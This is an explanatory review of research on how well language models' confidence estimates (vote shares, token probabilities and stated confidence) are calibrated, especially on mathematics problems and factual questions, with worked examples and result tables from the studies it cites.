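When a calculation has one correct answer, disagreement between a model's samples points to error, but the vote shares may still be miscalibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes that calibration depends on whether a model can predict its own final answer before it starts writing, which is easier for a trivia question than for a problem that takes a page of working.

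### Why pretraining could make vote shares accurate

The theory is about base models, which are trained only to predict text. Nakkiran and colleagues sample many outputs for one question and group them by final answer. They take the most common answer as the model's prediction and its share of the samples, called self-consistency, as the model's confidence.

Suppose that on some set of questions the most common answer has 70% of the samples but is right only 60% of the time. Pretraining minimizes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually followed. This model could lower its loss with a simple adjustment. Whenever the leading answer has a share of 70%, multiply the probability of every output that gives this answer by 0.64, then rescale so that all probabilities add up to one. The leading answer's share falls to 60%, and the average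 loss falls by

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023 \text{ nats per question}.$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type can lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining has already found every such gain that is easy to learn. Earlier theoretical work proves a weaker version of this assumption.

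Whether the adjustment is easy to learn depends on the length of the answer, because the model can only change the probability of one token at a time. Let $g_l$ be the chance that the output will end in the leading answer, given its first $l$ tokens. To carry out the adjustment, the model has to change each next-token probability to

$$P'(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x) \;\propto\; P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)\,\bigl[(1-g_l) + 0.64\,g_l\bigr].$$

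If the model answers the egg problem at once, the first token determines the answer. $g_1$ is 1 for the token "18" and 0 for "26", so the model only has to make "18" less likely. If it instead writes out a derivation that begins "After breakfast", $g_1$ is the chance that a calculation it has not yet done will end in 18. The model would need a good estimate of that chance from the first word onwards.

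Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could make the adjustment if these chances were available to it. They don't prove that training finds the circuit, so the full argument is a conjecture. The argument also covers only models trained with this loss, on questions similar to their training text, so they would not expect calibration on, for example, TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

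Even a base model that is poor at arithmetic can be calibrated without knowing the correct answer, if its guesses are widely spread. Under the theory, a chain of thought removes one reason to expect calibration, but it doesn't necessarily ruin calibration.

### The test on mathematics and trivia

To test the theory, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They tested both base models and instruction-tuned ones, which are trained further to follow requests. The mathematical datasets were GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, which consists mostly of synthetic competition-level problems derived from MATH. The other two datasets were TriviaQA and SimpleQA, whose short factual questions were chosen to be hard for OpenAI's GPT models.

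Each prompt contained five worked examples in one of three styles: a single word or phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought. The researchers used chain of thought only for mathematics. They drew 50 samples per question. A program extracted and standardized the mathematical answers, and a language model grouped the factual ones by meaning. Some models, especially Qwen, included written reasoning when the answer was supposed to be a bare number, so the researchers discarded mathematical "short answers" longer than 15 characters.

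Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on both mathematics and trivia when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Models with fewer than a billion parameters did about as well as large ones, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. When the base models wrote a chain of thought, their vote shares on both mathematical datasets became too low. The subject matter was not the cause, because the same models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately.

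Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated in all three styles, usually because they were overconfident. With a chain of thought, they were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. One comparison tested a single Mistral model at different stages of training. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers, with the same loss as pretraining, were better calibrated than a version then trained further with direct preference optimization, which rewards preferred answers over rejected ones.

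### Correct answers that win by too little

Reasoning makes a base model underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to grading only the model's most common answer. On GSM8K with a chain of thought, that answer is almost always right, even though it often has only a weak plurality.

If the correct answer gets 35 of 50 samples on each of ten problems like the egg problem, and the other 15 are split among various wrong answers, voting solves all ten. Accuracy is then 100%, but the average confidence is only 70%, so the ECE is 0.30. The vote share is too low as a measure of confidence in the winning answer, but it is exactly right for a single solution, because a new attempt has a 70% chance of being correct.

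This pattern is likely when a problem has only one correct answer. Correct solutions all reach 18, while different mistakes lead to different wrong numbers, so 18 can beat every other answer by a wide margin without making up a large share of the samples. The overconfidence of instruction-tuned models on competition problems suggests that harder questions can produce the opposite pattern, with many samples giving the same wrong number. Other experiments count these repeated errors with reasoning switched on and off.

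Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found better calibration after long reasoning. They sampled ten solutions per question from instruction-tuned and reasoning models on seven datasets, including GSM8K, the simpler word problems of SVAMP, and scientific calculations from SciBench. Vote shares were well calibrated across model families and task types. However, the experiment excluded base models because these performed poorly on long-form questions, so the result doesn't cover the models that were most clearly underconfident in the earlier work. One of the summary measures, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, is also lenient, because vote shares that were 20 points too low in every bin would still correlate perfectly with accuracy. The calibration plots are stronger evidence because they would show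 such a shift.

Both sets of results are compatible with the theory, which makes no prediction for models that reason at length after reinforcement learning. Their calibration has to be measured on problems of the relevant difficulty.

### Can a model predict its own answers?

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. If calibration depends on a model's ability to predict its own answer distribution, then models for which this prediction is easy should be better calibrated. They gave each of five Qwen2.5 base models an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be trained while the original model stays fixed. For each GSM8K question, they collected 50 final answers from the original model and trained the adapter to produce those answers immediately. In the chain-of-thought case, the adapter had to give, without any working, the answer that the model would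 have reached after its working, whether or not that answer was correct.

Success meant matching the original model's answer distribution $p$, whatever the correct answer was. For an adapter with distribution $q$, the remaining error on one question is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = -\sum_a p(a)\ln q(a) - H(p).$$

In the egg problem, $p$ is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and $H(p)$ is 0.80 nats. An adapter that predicted 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would have a loss of 1.00 nats, and so an error of 0.20. Subtracting the entropy avoids penalizing the adapter for variation in the answers from run to run.

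On 2,000 held-out questions, models whose adapters had a small error were well calibrated. The chain-of-thought cases had both large errors and poor calibration, as the theory predicts. But there are only 15 points, from five models and three styles, and the five chain-of-thought points could differ from the rest for some other reason. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, provides the most useful point because it is an exception to the split by style. It was poorly calibrated when it answered in a sentence, and its adapter also had a large error. That fits the proposed mechanism better than an explanation based on chains of thought alone, although one case is weak evidence.

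### Stated confidence improves after reasoning

Reasoning can have the opposite effect on verbalized confidence. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) asked a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1 for an answer and a percentage confidence. They varied how many tokens of reasoning it wrote first, cutting it off at the limit or appending "Wait," to make it continue. Their 270 questions came from GSM8K, AIME 2024, TriviaQA, SimpleQA and MMLU, with the multiple-choice options removed. For comparison, they computed semantic entropy from ten answers the model gave without reasoning. These ten answers used about 200 tokens in total.

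| Method | Facts: accuracy | Facts: AUROC | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 51% | 0.66 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence after about 200 tokens | 53% | 0.84 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy of ten short answers | 47% | 0.89 | 25% | 0.86 |

On factual questions, reasoning hardly changed accuracy but made stated confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On mathematics it improved both, though stated confidence came close to semantic entropy only after about 3,500 tokens. However, the two methods were scored on different answers. Semantic entropy was tested on short answers, three quarters of which were wrong, while stated confidence was tested on detecting the errors that remained after reasoning. Those errors may be harder to detect, which may partly explain why stated confidence had a lower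 AUROC on mathematics.

Reasoning improved the model's discrimination, but its confidence was too high. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, accuracy rose from 41% to 63% and AUROC from 0.56 to 0.80. Average confidence was about 95% on right answers and about 80% on wrong ones, which gives an overall average of about 89%, or 26 points above accuracy. The ECE must be at least as large as this gap.

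Podolak and Verma argue that the model has no internal confidence it can read out and has to discover its uncertainty by writing down alternatives. To support this, they gave the chain of thought to a second model, GPT-4o mini, and asked it to predict the final answer. With 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the entropy of its predictions had an AUROC of 0.84 for detecting errors, against 0.85 for the first model's own stated confidence. The text evidently contained most of the useful information, but the second model did not simply recover the first one's confidence, since the two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57.

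The broader claim goes further than the evidence. A model may have information about its uncertainty that it does not state when asked. Nakkiran and colleagues' adapters could predict a model's distribution of short answers before the model had written anything, which requires such information to be present in the network. Those were Qwen base models, and Podolak and Verma tested only one reasoning model, so both results could be true. The prompt may also have contributed to the improvement, because it included instructions to keep re-evaluating confidence and to reason about confidence as well as the answer.

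### More effort and more confident errors

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared low, medium and high reasoning effort in OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked the models to state their confidence and measured its calibration, not its discrimination. Four of their five datasets were multiple-choice and the fifth was SimpleQA. The only mathematics was an abstract algebra subset of MMLU, so the results provide little evidence about derivations.

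On average, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration, but the results varied by dataset. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. If these are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, stated confidence rose by about 5 points, less than accuracy did. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose a little, but ECE rose more than accuracy did.

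Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. The ECE on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. When every answer is wrong, the accuracy in each bin is zero and the ECE equals the average confidence, so o3-mini's confidence in its persistent errors rose by about 7 points. This is consistent with the average improvement, because the selected set leaves out every mistake that more reasoning corrected.

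Mei and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Podolak and Verma's. If extra effort raises confidence by 7 points on wrong answers and by at least as much on right ones, discrimination can stay the same or improve while the wrong answers become more misleading. The two experiments also have different baselines. Podolak and Verma's largest gains came from going from no reasoning to the first few hundred tokens, whereas even Mei and colleagues' lowest effort setting included some reasoning.

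Mei and colleagues gave a model's chain of thought to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to look for flaws before stating a new confidence in the original answer. This made o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 less overconfident, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude became more overconfident after rereading. A neutral request to reconsider the confidence worked less well.

### How much of the conflict comes from the measure

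Distinguishing vote shares, token probabilities and stated confidence resolves part of the disagreement. For example, the egg solution that skips the baking ends in 13 × 2 = 26. Over many runs, 26 gets 20% of the votes. But after writing that line, the model will almost certainly copy 26 into its final answer, so the token probability of the answer is close to 1. The vote share estimates $P(a)$, averaged over all the chains the model might write, while the token probability is $P(a \mid r)$ for the one chain $r$ that it did write. The model's stated confidence, perhaps 90%, may differ from both.

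A model's confidence before reasoning can also estimate P(IK), and its confidence afterwards can estimate P(True). *CALIBER* (2026) builds this distinction into its training method.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) compared several confidence measures in models that take images as well as text, using four datasets that included MathVista, a collection of visual mathematics problems. After written reasoning, the probabilities of the answer tokens became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, even where accuracy improved. Agreement between ten samples remained reliable and often improved, while the results for self-reported confidence were mixed. In one example, the model answered 3 inches for a length that was actually 2, and the probability of this wrong answer rose as the reasoning converged on it. Doubt about the image could be a special problem for these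 models, but the rise in an answer's probability as reasoning converges on it doesn't depend on images.

A single kind of confidence can look better or worse depending on the measure. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned models. It asked all of them to reason before stating their confidence, so the comparison is between long, trained reasoning and ordinary step-by-step answers. The study ran the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 five times.

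| Model | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | AIME AUROC | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, reasoning | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 0.702 | 0.611 |
| DeepSeek-V3, instruction-tuned | 23.0% | 0.570 | 0.798 | 0.515 | 0.695 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 68.0% | 0.136 | 0.942 | 0.324 | 0.705 |

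Most of the fall in ECE on AIME comes from better mathematics rather than greater self-knowledge. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, average confidence was about 85% for the instruction-tuned Qwen model and 90% for the reasoning model, so it rose slightly while accuracy moved closer to it. For the two DeepSeek models, the figures are 80% and 82%. Mei and colleagues also found that ECE fell almost in step with rising accuracy across datasets for three of their four models. The rise in AUROC on AIME is better evidence that reasoning models state their confidence more informatively. On SimpleQA, where longer reasoning barely improved the Qwen model's accuracy, its ECE got worse and its AUROC did not improve.

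Nakkiran and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to break the calibration of vote shares, but Zeng and colleagues found that it often improved stated confidence. Skywork-32B, which its developers trained further from the distilled Qwen model, had a lower ECE on AIME (0.183) and a higher AUROC (0.928) than that model. Its accuracy was lower, at 51.3%, so higher accuracy cannot explain the improvement. By the same calculation, its average stated confidence must have fallen from about 90% to 70%.

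Differences in measurement explain only part of the disagreement. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health, and found that larger reasoning budgets consistently made calibration worse. Reasoning models reached 48.7% accuracy, while a system that searched for evidence reached 89.3%. As in the STARD10 example, more reasoning cannot supply a fact the model lacks. This would explain why reasoning helps less on SimpleQA than on AIME, but not why it improved the ranking of factual answers in Podolak and Verma's experiment.

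### Longer reasoning as a sign of doubt

Long chains of thought often accompany low confidence, which seems to conflict with the finding that more effort raises confidence. Zeng and colleagues found that on science questions, longer chains went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports a strong negative correlation between chain length and confidence on tasks with several solutions. Hard questions can lead a model both to write more and to express more doubt. These correlations are across different questions, so they don't show how writing more about the same question would affect the model's confidence.

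*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models became better calibrated over the course of their own chains of thought, but that forcing them to continue by appending "Wait," for additional rounds did not necessarily improve calibration further. The paper attributes this to the quality of the reasoning mattering more than the quantity. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that suppressing or inserting phrases that express confidence changed the length of the reasoning considerably, but changes in length had no consistent association with changes in confidence. Making a solution longer is therefore not a reliable way to get a more accurate confidence estimate, although an unusually long solution can be a reason to check the answer.

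## Experiments that ask for a list of possible answers

A model may state 90% confidence in one answer without having considered any others. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) tested whether confidence estimates improve when the model must list competing answers and divide its confidence among them. This method, called a verbalized probability distribution, worked well on open-ended questions. But on olympiad mathematics, the same model got more problems wrong, and its confidence estimates were worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

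### Three ways to ask

Wang and colleagues compared three prompts, and in each they told the model to reason step by step first. In one, they asked for a single answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. In another, they asked for the two best guesses and a probability for each. In the third, the distribution prompt, they asked for fewer than five possible answers, always including "None of the above", with probabilities that sum to one.

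They give "What was Michael Jackson's first album?" as a question to which several answers can seem plausible. Invented replies to it show how the formats differ:

| Prompt | Reply | Confidence in the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | *Off the Wall* 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Two guesses | *Off the Wall* 0.70, *Got to Be There* 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Distribution | *Off the Wall* 0.45, *Got to Be There* 0.35, *Ben* 0.10, none of the above 0.10 | 0.45 |

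The answer with the highest probability becomes the final answer, and only its probability is used to compute the Brier score, ECE and AUROC. Jackson's first solo album was *Got to Be There*, so all three replies are wrong, but their Brier scores differ (0.81, 0.49 and 0.20).

Lower confidence isn't always better. In a multiple-choice example from the study, the model chose the same option under all three prompts, with confidences of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.60. By the Brier score, 0.60 scores better than 0.98 only if fewer than 79% of such answers are right.

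### The gain on open-ended questions

The open-ended test combined 1,000 HotpotQA questions, without the supporting articles, and 644 clinical cases that require a diagnosis. These are the averages over the two sets for a small model and a larger one:

| Model and prompt | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, one answer | 0.303 | 0.645 | 0.609 | 0.630 |
| Qwen3-4B, two guesses | 0.310 | 0.640 | 0.539 | 0.570 |
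| Qwen3-4B, distribution | 0.324 | 0.681 | 0.333 | 0.331 |
| GPT-4.1, one answer | 0.672 | 0.679 | 0.288 | 0.277 |
| GPT-4.1, two guesses | 0.648 | 0.705 | 0.240 | 0.186 |
| GPT-4.1, distribution | 0.669 | 0.718 | 0.210 | 0.100 |

Most of the small model's gain comes from lower confidence. If Qwen3-4B was overconfident throughout, its average confidence (accuracy plus ECE) fell from about 0.93 to 0.66, while its AUROC rose by less than 0.04. Its Brier score of 0.333 is still much worse than the roughly 0.22 that a constant forecast equal to its accuracy would get. GPT-4.1's score of 0.210 is slightly better than that of its own constant forecast. For GPT-5-mini, a stronger model that reasons at length, the distribution prompt made almost no difference to the Brier score on either set.

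Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt. Without "None of the above", Qwen3-4B's Brier score rose from 0.333 to 0.476, because the model had to divide all the probability among the answers it listed. Without the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, it rose to 0.421. When the researchers divided those unconstrained numbers by their total, which would turn 0.70 and 0.40 into 0.64 and 0.36, the Brier score fell to 0.306, but AUROC was only 0.636. The division alone therefore reduces overconfidence, while requiring the model to produce numbers that sum to one seems to improve the ranking. A longer prompt that told the model to consider alternatives but didn't ask for a distribution scored 0.433 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.336 for the distribution and 0.632 for plain confidence.

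Even a well-calibrated list may not match the answers a model would give. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, asked 20 models to summarize all their possible answers to factual questions, and compared each summary with 50 sampled answers. For most models, the summary matched the samples no better than a single ordinary answer did. Summaries written after drawing 10 or 20 samples matched better. On 36% of questions, Qwen2.5-72B's reasoning produced several possible answers even though its samples all agreed. Spurious alternatives can still improve the calibration of an overconfident model by lowering its confidence.

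### The reversal on olympiad problems

Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to repeat the comparison on the text-only problems in OlympiadBench. They also trained the model with each prompt on 2,359 MATH problems that it had failed at least once in four attempts. The training rewarded correct answers and accurate confidence.

| Prompt | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.734 | 0.741 | 0.240 | 0.239 |
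| Two guesses | 0.684 | 0.774 | 0.271 | 0.281 |
| Distribution | 0.670 | 0.653 | 0.298 | 0.305 |
| One answer, after training | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.225 | 0.229 |
| Two guesses, after training | 0.729 | 0.786 | 0.196 | 0.201 |
| Distribution, after training | 0.740 | 0.775 | 0.201 | 0.205 |

Before training, the distribution prompt did worse than plain confidence on every measure. It had lowered confidence by 27 points on the factual questions, but here the model still put nearly all its probability on one answer. The same calculation as before gives an average confidence of about 0.97 for all three prompts. The distribution prompt lowered accuracy by 6.4 points, which accounts for almost all of the 6.6-point rise in ECE.

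The result comes from one small model on one dataset and has no error margins. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites it as a case where a verbalized distribution did worse than plain confidence.

### Are there too few alternatives to name?

Wang and colleagues argue that the reversal occurs because each step in mathematical reasoning is usually either right or wrong, which leaves little room for alternative outcomes, whereas several answers to a factual question can seem plausible.

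HotpotQA questions also have a single correct answer, so that can't be the whole difference between them and math problems. It is also harder for a model to produce a plausible wrong answer to a math problem. A model can recall *Off the Wall* without any working, but to give 26 as an alternative to 18 in the egg problem, it has to repeat the calculation and leave out the baking. Qwen3-4B got more than a quarter of the olympiad problems wrong, so plausible wrong answers existed, but it may not have been able to find them after completing one derivation. This explanation fits the unchanged average confidence of 0.97.

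Multiple-choice mathematics partly tests this explanation, because the question supplies the alternatives. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam collection, the distribution prompt had a slightly better Brier score than plain confidence (0.066 versus 0.072). The reversal therefore disappeared, as expected if the explanation is right. But the gain was much smaller than in law, where the Brier score fell from 0.580 to 0.322, and these mathematics questions were much easier for the model than olympiad problems.

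Two other results are harder to explain by a shortage of alternative answers. AUROC on OlympiadBench rose from 0.741 to 0.774 with two guesses, so giving a second answer seems to have helped the model recognize its errors. After training, both list formats had better Brier scores than plain confidence at almost the same accuracy, so a model can evidently learn to use such a list on mathematics.

The explanation also doesn't account for the loss of accuracy. A model that finds no alternatives could give 18 a probability of 0.97, assign 0.03 to "None of the above" and solve as many problems as before.

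### Does the request disturb the solving?

Asking for a list would lower accuracy if producing it interfered with the derivation, or if the model solved the problem but ranked another answer first. *DirEAG* (Xu, Zhu and Gao, 2026) provides evidence of the second problem. It tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, SVAMP and GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. Asking for five candidates in one reply, instead of one answer with a confidence level, lowered accuracy in six of the nine model-dataset pairs. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 75.8% to 58.5% and Mistral-7B from 52.6% to 7.3%.

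Mistral sometimes wrote a ranked list with a wrong answer at the top, then derived the correct answer in the explanation below it. Wang and colleagues had the model reason before it listed answers, so the order of writing is less likely to explain their result. Comparing the last line of each derivation with the top answer on the list would show how often the model solved a problem and then ranked another answer first.

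Despite the lower accuracy, AUROC rose in eight of Xu and colleagues' nine comparisons, much as it did with two guesses on OlympiadBench. Some of that rise may be artificial, because a list that doesn't match the model's derivation adds errors that could be easy to detect.

The loss of accuracy also occurs outside mathematics. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained models to give one medical diagnosis, then prompted them for three. The accuracy of the top diagnosis fell from 50% to 42% for one model and from 55% to 32% for another. A lack of alternatives can't explain this drop, because several diagnoses are usually plausible. A mismatch between the training and test formats is a more likely cause.

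Other prompt changes can lower accuracy as much as asking for a distribution did. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), placing mathematics questions inside a description of a strategic game lowered accuracy by 6.1 points, even without a request for a list of alternatives. The cause is unknown. Adding neutral text to a plain prompt did not lower accuracy, but the added text also spelled out the answer format, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

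Asking a model for a single confidence seems to change few of its answers. In *Darmok* (2026), an experiment on 463 crossword clues, removing the request for confidence left 98.4% of Gemini's answers and 95.9% of Claude's unchanged. Two runs of the same prompt agree about as often.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compared a Qwen model's activations for right and wrong answers, and for high and low stated confidence, to find the direction in which each signal varies. The two directions were weakly aligned when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem (cosine similarity up to 0.26), but largely opposed when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in one reply (as low as −0.63). This opposition could make stated confidence less accurate, but it doesn't explain why lists did worse than the one-answer prompt on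 OlympiadBench, because both prompts combined solving and rating.

### Solving first and listing afterwards

An experiment could separate the two explanations by fixing the answer before the model considers alternatives. The model would solve each olympiad problem with an ordinary prompt. In a fresh prompt, it would then see the problem and its answer, list alternatives and assign probabilities to all of them. The researchers would score the probability of the original answer, whatever its rank, so accuracy could not change. The experiment needs four versions of the second prompt:

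| Second prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|
| State a confidence in the answer | The effect of asking again after solving |
| List alternatives and give a distribution | Whether lists help once they can't affect the solution |
| Give a distribution over wrong answers from the model's other attempts | Whether the difficulty lies in naming alternatives |
| Follow equally demanding format rules, without alternatives | The effect of a longer and more complicated prompt |

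If the model's own list improves on plain confidence, interference with the solving probably caused much of the original reversal. If only the supplied wrong answers help, the model is poor at generating alternatives. If neither helps, the model can't distinguish a right answer from a plausible wrong one even when given both. The first version is a necessary baseline because *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence stated after solving was better than confidence stated beforehand, with the largest gains on mathematics.

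Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, built a method with this order for factual questions. The model answers, generates alternatives and rates each one in a separate prompt. If $f(a_0)$ is the confidence in the original answer and $f(a_k)$ the confidence in alternative $k$, the basic calculation for mutually exclusive answers is

$$f_{\text{norm}}(a_0) = \frac{f(a_0)}{\max\bigl(1,\; f(a_0) + \sum_k f(a_k)\bigr)}.$$

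For the egg problem, ratings of 0.9 for 18, 0.6 for 26 and 0.3 for 14 would give a confidence of 0.9/1.8 = 0.5 in 18. If the model rejected both alternatives, its confidence would stay at 0.9. Dividing by the sum corrects for a tendency to accept whatever answer the prompt contains. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured this tendency and found that separate ratings of four mutually exclusive options added up to between 135% and 315% on average, depending on the method and on whether the option appeared as the model's own answer or the user's.

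Combined with agreement between samples, the method lowered ECE by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on SimpleQA compared with the best competing method. Wang and Stengel-Eskin did not test mathematics. For factual questions, the method needs an extra model to check that the alternative answers contradict one another. Two different numbers always do, so this step would be simpler for a calculation. It would be harder to generate wrong numbers that the model would rate as plausible. An alternative such as 1,000 dollars for the eggs would get a rating near zero and leave the original confidence as it was.

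Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, used a similar calculation with P(True) on a stream of 2,000 questions, a quarter of them from GSM8K. For Llama 3.2-3B, comparing each answer with alternatives lowered ECE from 0.161 to 0.065. This is weak evidence that the alternatives help on mathematics. The other three datasets are multiple-choice, so GSM8K was the only one for which the model had to invent them. The formula also compresses the scores. With four alternatives and the setting for this model, an answer with a P(True) of 1 against alternatives at 0 gets

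$$\frac{e^{1/0.7}}{e^{1/0.7} + 4} \approx 0.51,$$

so no GSM8K answer can have a confidence above 51%. A narrow range near the model's average accuracy can produce a low ECE even if the alternatives contribute little.

### Combining several stated confidences

Another way to get competing answers is to ask for one answer several times. Xu and colleagues used five prompts that encourage the model to be anywhere from very cautious to very confident, and collected an answer and a confidence from each. Their method, DirEAG, converts these reports into a probability distribution over the answers plus a "null" state, meaning that none of them is right. The null state serves the same purpose as "None of the above", but the model never has to write it.

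The method first corrects each confidence for the bias of its prompt, which it learns from problems with known answers. Let $\tilde q_\ell$ be the corrected confidence from prompt $\ell$ and $w_\ell$ the learned weight of that prompt. Each answer $a$ and the null state $\emptyset$ receive the evidence

$$\alpha(a) = \alpha_0 + \sum_{\ell:\,a_\ell = a} w_\ell \tilde q_\ell, \qquad \alpha(\emptyset) = \alpha_0 + \beta_0 + \gamma\sum_{\ell} w_\ell (1-\tilde q_\ell),$$

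where $\alpha_0$ is a small starting amount, and $\beta_0$ and $\gamma$ control how readily the method concludes that every answer is wrong. Dividing by the total gives probabilities. Suppose three prompts give 18 with corrected confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two give 26 with 0.6 and 0.5. With all weights and $\gamma$ equal to 1, $\alpha_0 = 0.1$ and $\beta_0 = 0$, the evidence is 2.5 for 18, 1.2 for 26 and 1.6 for the null state. The probabilities are 0.47, 0.23 and 0.30. A final correction, also learned from problems with known answers, adjusts the 0.47 to match how often answers with that score are right.

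Results for Qwen2.5-7B show how much each part of the method contributes. "Recalibrated answer counts" uses the same five prompts and the final correction but ignores the stated confidences.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K ECE | GSM8K AUROC | GSM-Hard accuracy | GSM-Hard ECE | GSM-Hard AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated confidence | 75.8% | 0.215 | 0.708 | 35.2% | 0.595 | 0.666 |
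| Five candidates in one reply | 58.5% | 0.302 | 0.855 | 37.9% | 0.551 | 0.719 |
| Self-consistency, five samples | 92.7% | 0.017 | 0.854 | 55.9% | 0.213 | 0.811 |
| Recalibrated answer counts | 88.6% | 0.037 | 0.857 | 43.9% | 0.030 | 0.830 |
| DirEAG | 89.1% | 0.028 | 0.862 | 44.6% | 0.056 | 0.844 |

Counting answers and correcting the scale account for most of the improvement over a single stated confidence. The full method had a lower ECE than recalibrated counts in five of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and a higher ECE in the other four. The stated confidences helped most on GSM-Hard, where they raised AUROC for all three models. Self-consistency solved more problems than the full method for two of the three models, and its ECE was calculated without any correction using known answers.

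### Training a model to write competing answers

Puri and colleagues used training instead of the distribution prompt. They taught Qwen3-8B to reason about several hypotheses in one chain of thought and end with three different answers, each with a confidence. They tested the model on medical diagnosis, short programming tasks and HotpotQA questions with some or all of the relevant passages removed, but not on mathematics.

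On diagnosis, the three answers included more correct conditions than three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer with a confidence, and took 510 tokens instead of 1,378. But the top answer was less accurate, at 43% against 55%. On the programming tasks, the top answer was more accurate, at 48% against 27%, so generating alternatives may help even on well-specified problems where a program can check the result. However, two correct programs can use different algorithms, so an alternative program may also be right, whereas the egg problem has only one correct number.

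HotpotQA was the only dataset on which the top answer was less well calibrated than the answer from the model trained to give a single answer and confidence, with an ECE of 0.31 against 0.13. The training rules allowed the three confidences to sum to less than one, but they tended to sum to one even though the correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. On a hard olympiad problem, a model that has made an early mistake may likewise list three wrong answers and leave no probability for the right one.

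## Experiments that sample many solutions and compare answers

Repeated sampling can find competing answers that a model would not list. For example, after deriving 18 for the egg problem, a model may fail to name 26 as an alternative but reach 26 when it solves the problem again from the beginning. The method has two weaknesses. A program has to decide which answers are the same, and a model may make the same mistake every time.

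### From solutions to votes

Before a program can count votes, it has to extract the final answer from each solution and merge equivalent answers, and both steps can introduce errors. For example, a program that takes the last number in a solution as the answer extracts 18 from "she sells 9 eggs and earns 18 dollars" but 9 from "she earns 18 dollars by selling 9 eggs", so it treats two solutions that agree as different. Müller and colleagues reduced this risk by using a separate prompt to extract each solution's numerical answer.

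The answers 1/2 and 0.5 belong in one group, as do "18" and "18 dollars". But a program that rounds answers to one decimal place merges too much, because it groups 0.33 with 0.34 and hides a real disagreement.

Some solutions contain no answer, often because the model reached its token limit. If five of ten samples give 18, two give 26 and three give nothing, the vote share of 18 is 0.71 when the program ignores the empty solutions and 0.50 when it counts them. This choice matters most on hard problems. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, allowed up to 32,768 tokens per solution, but Qwen3-8B still produced no usable answer in 7.8% of its reasoning attempts at AIME problems, compared with 0.5% on MATH-500.

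Multiple-choice tests avoid most of these problems, but a model may reply with a value instead of a letter. One model appeared to give 20 different answers on a four-option test until Althoubi excluded the responses that matched no option.

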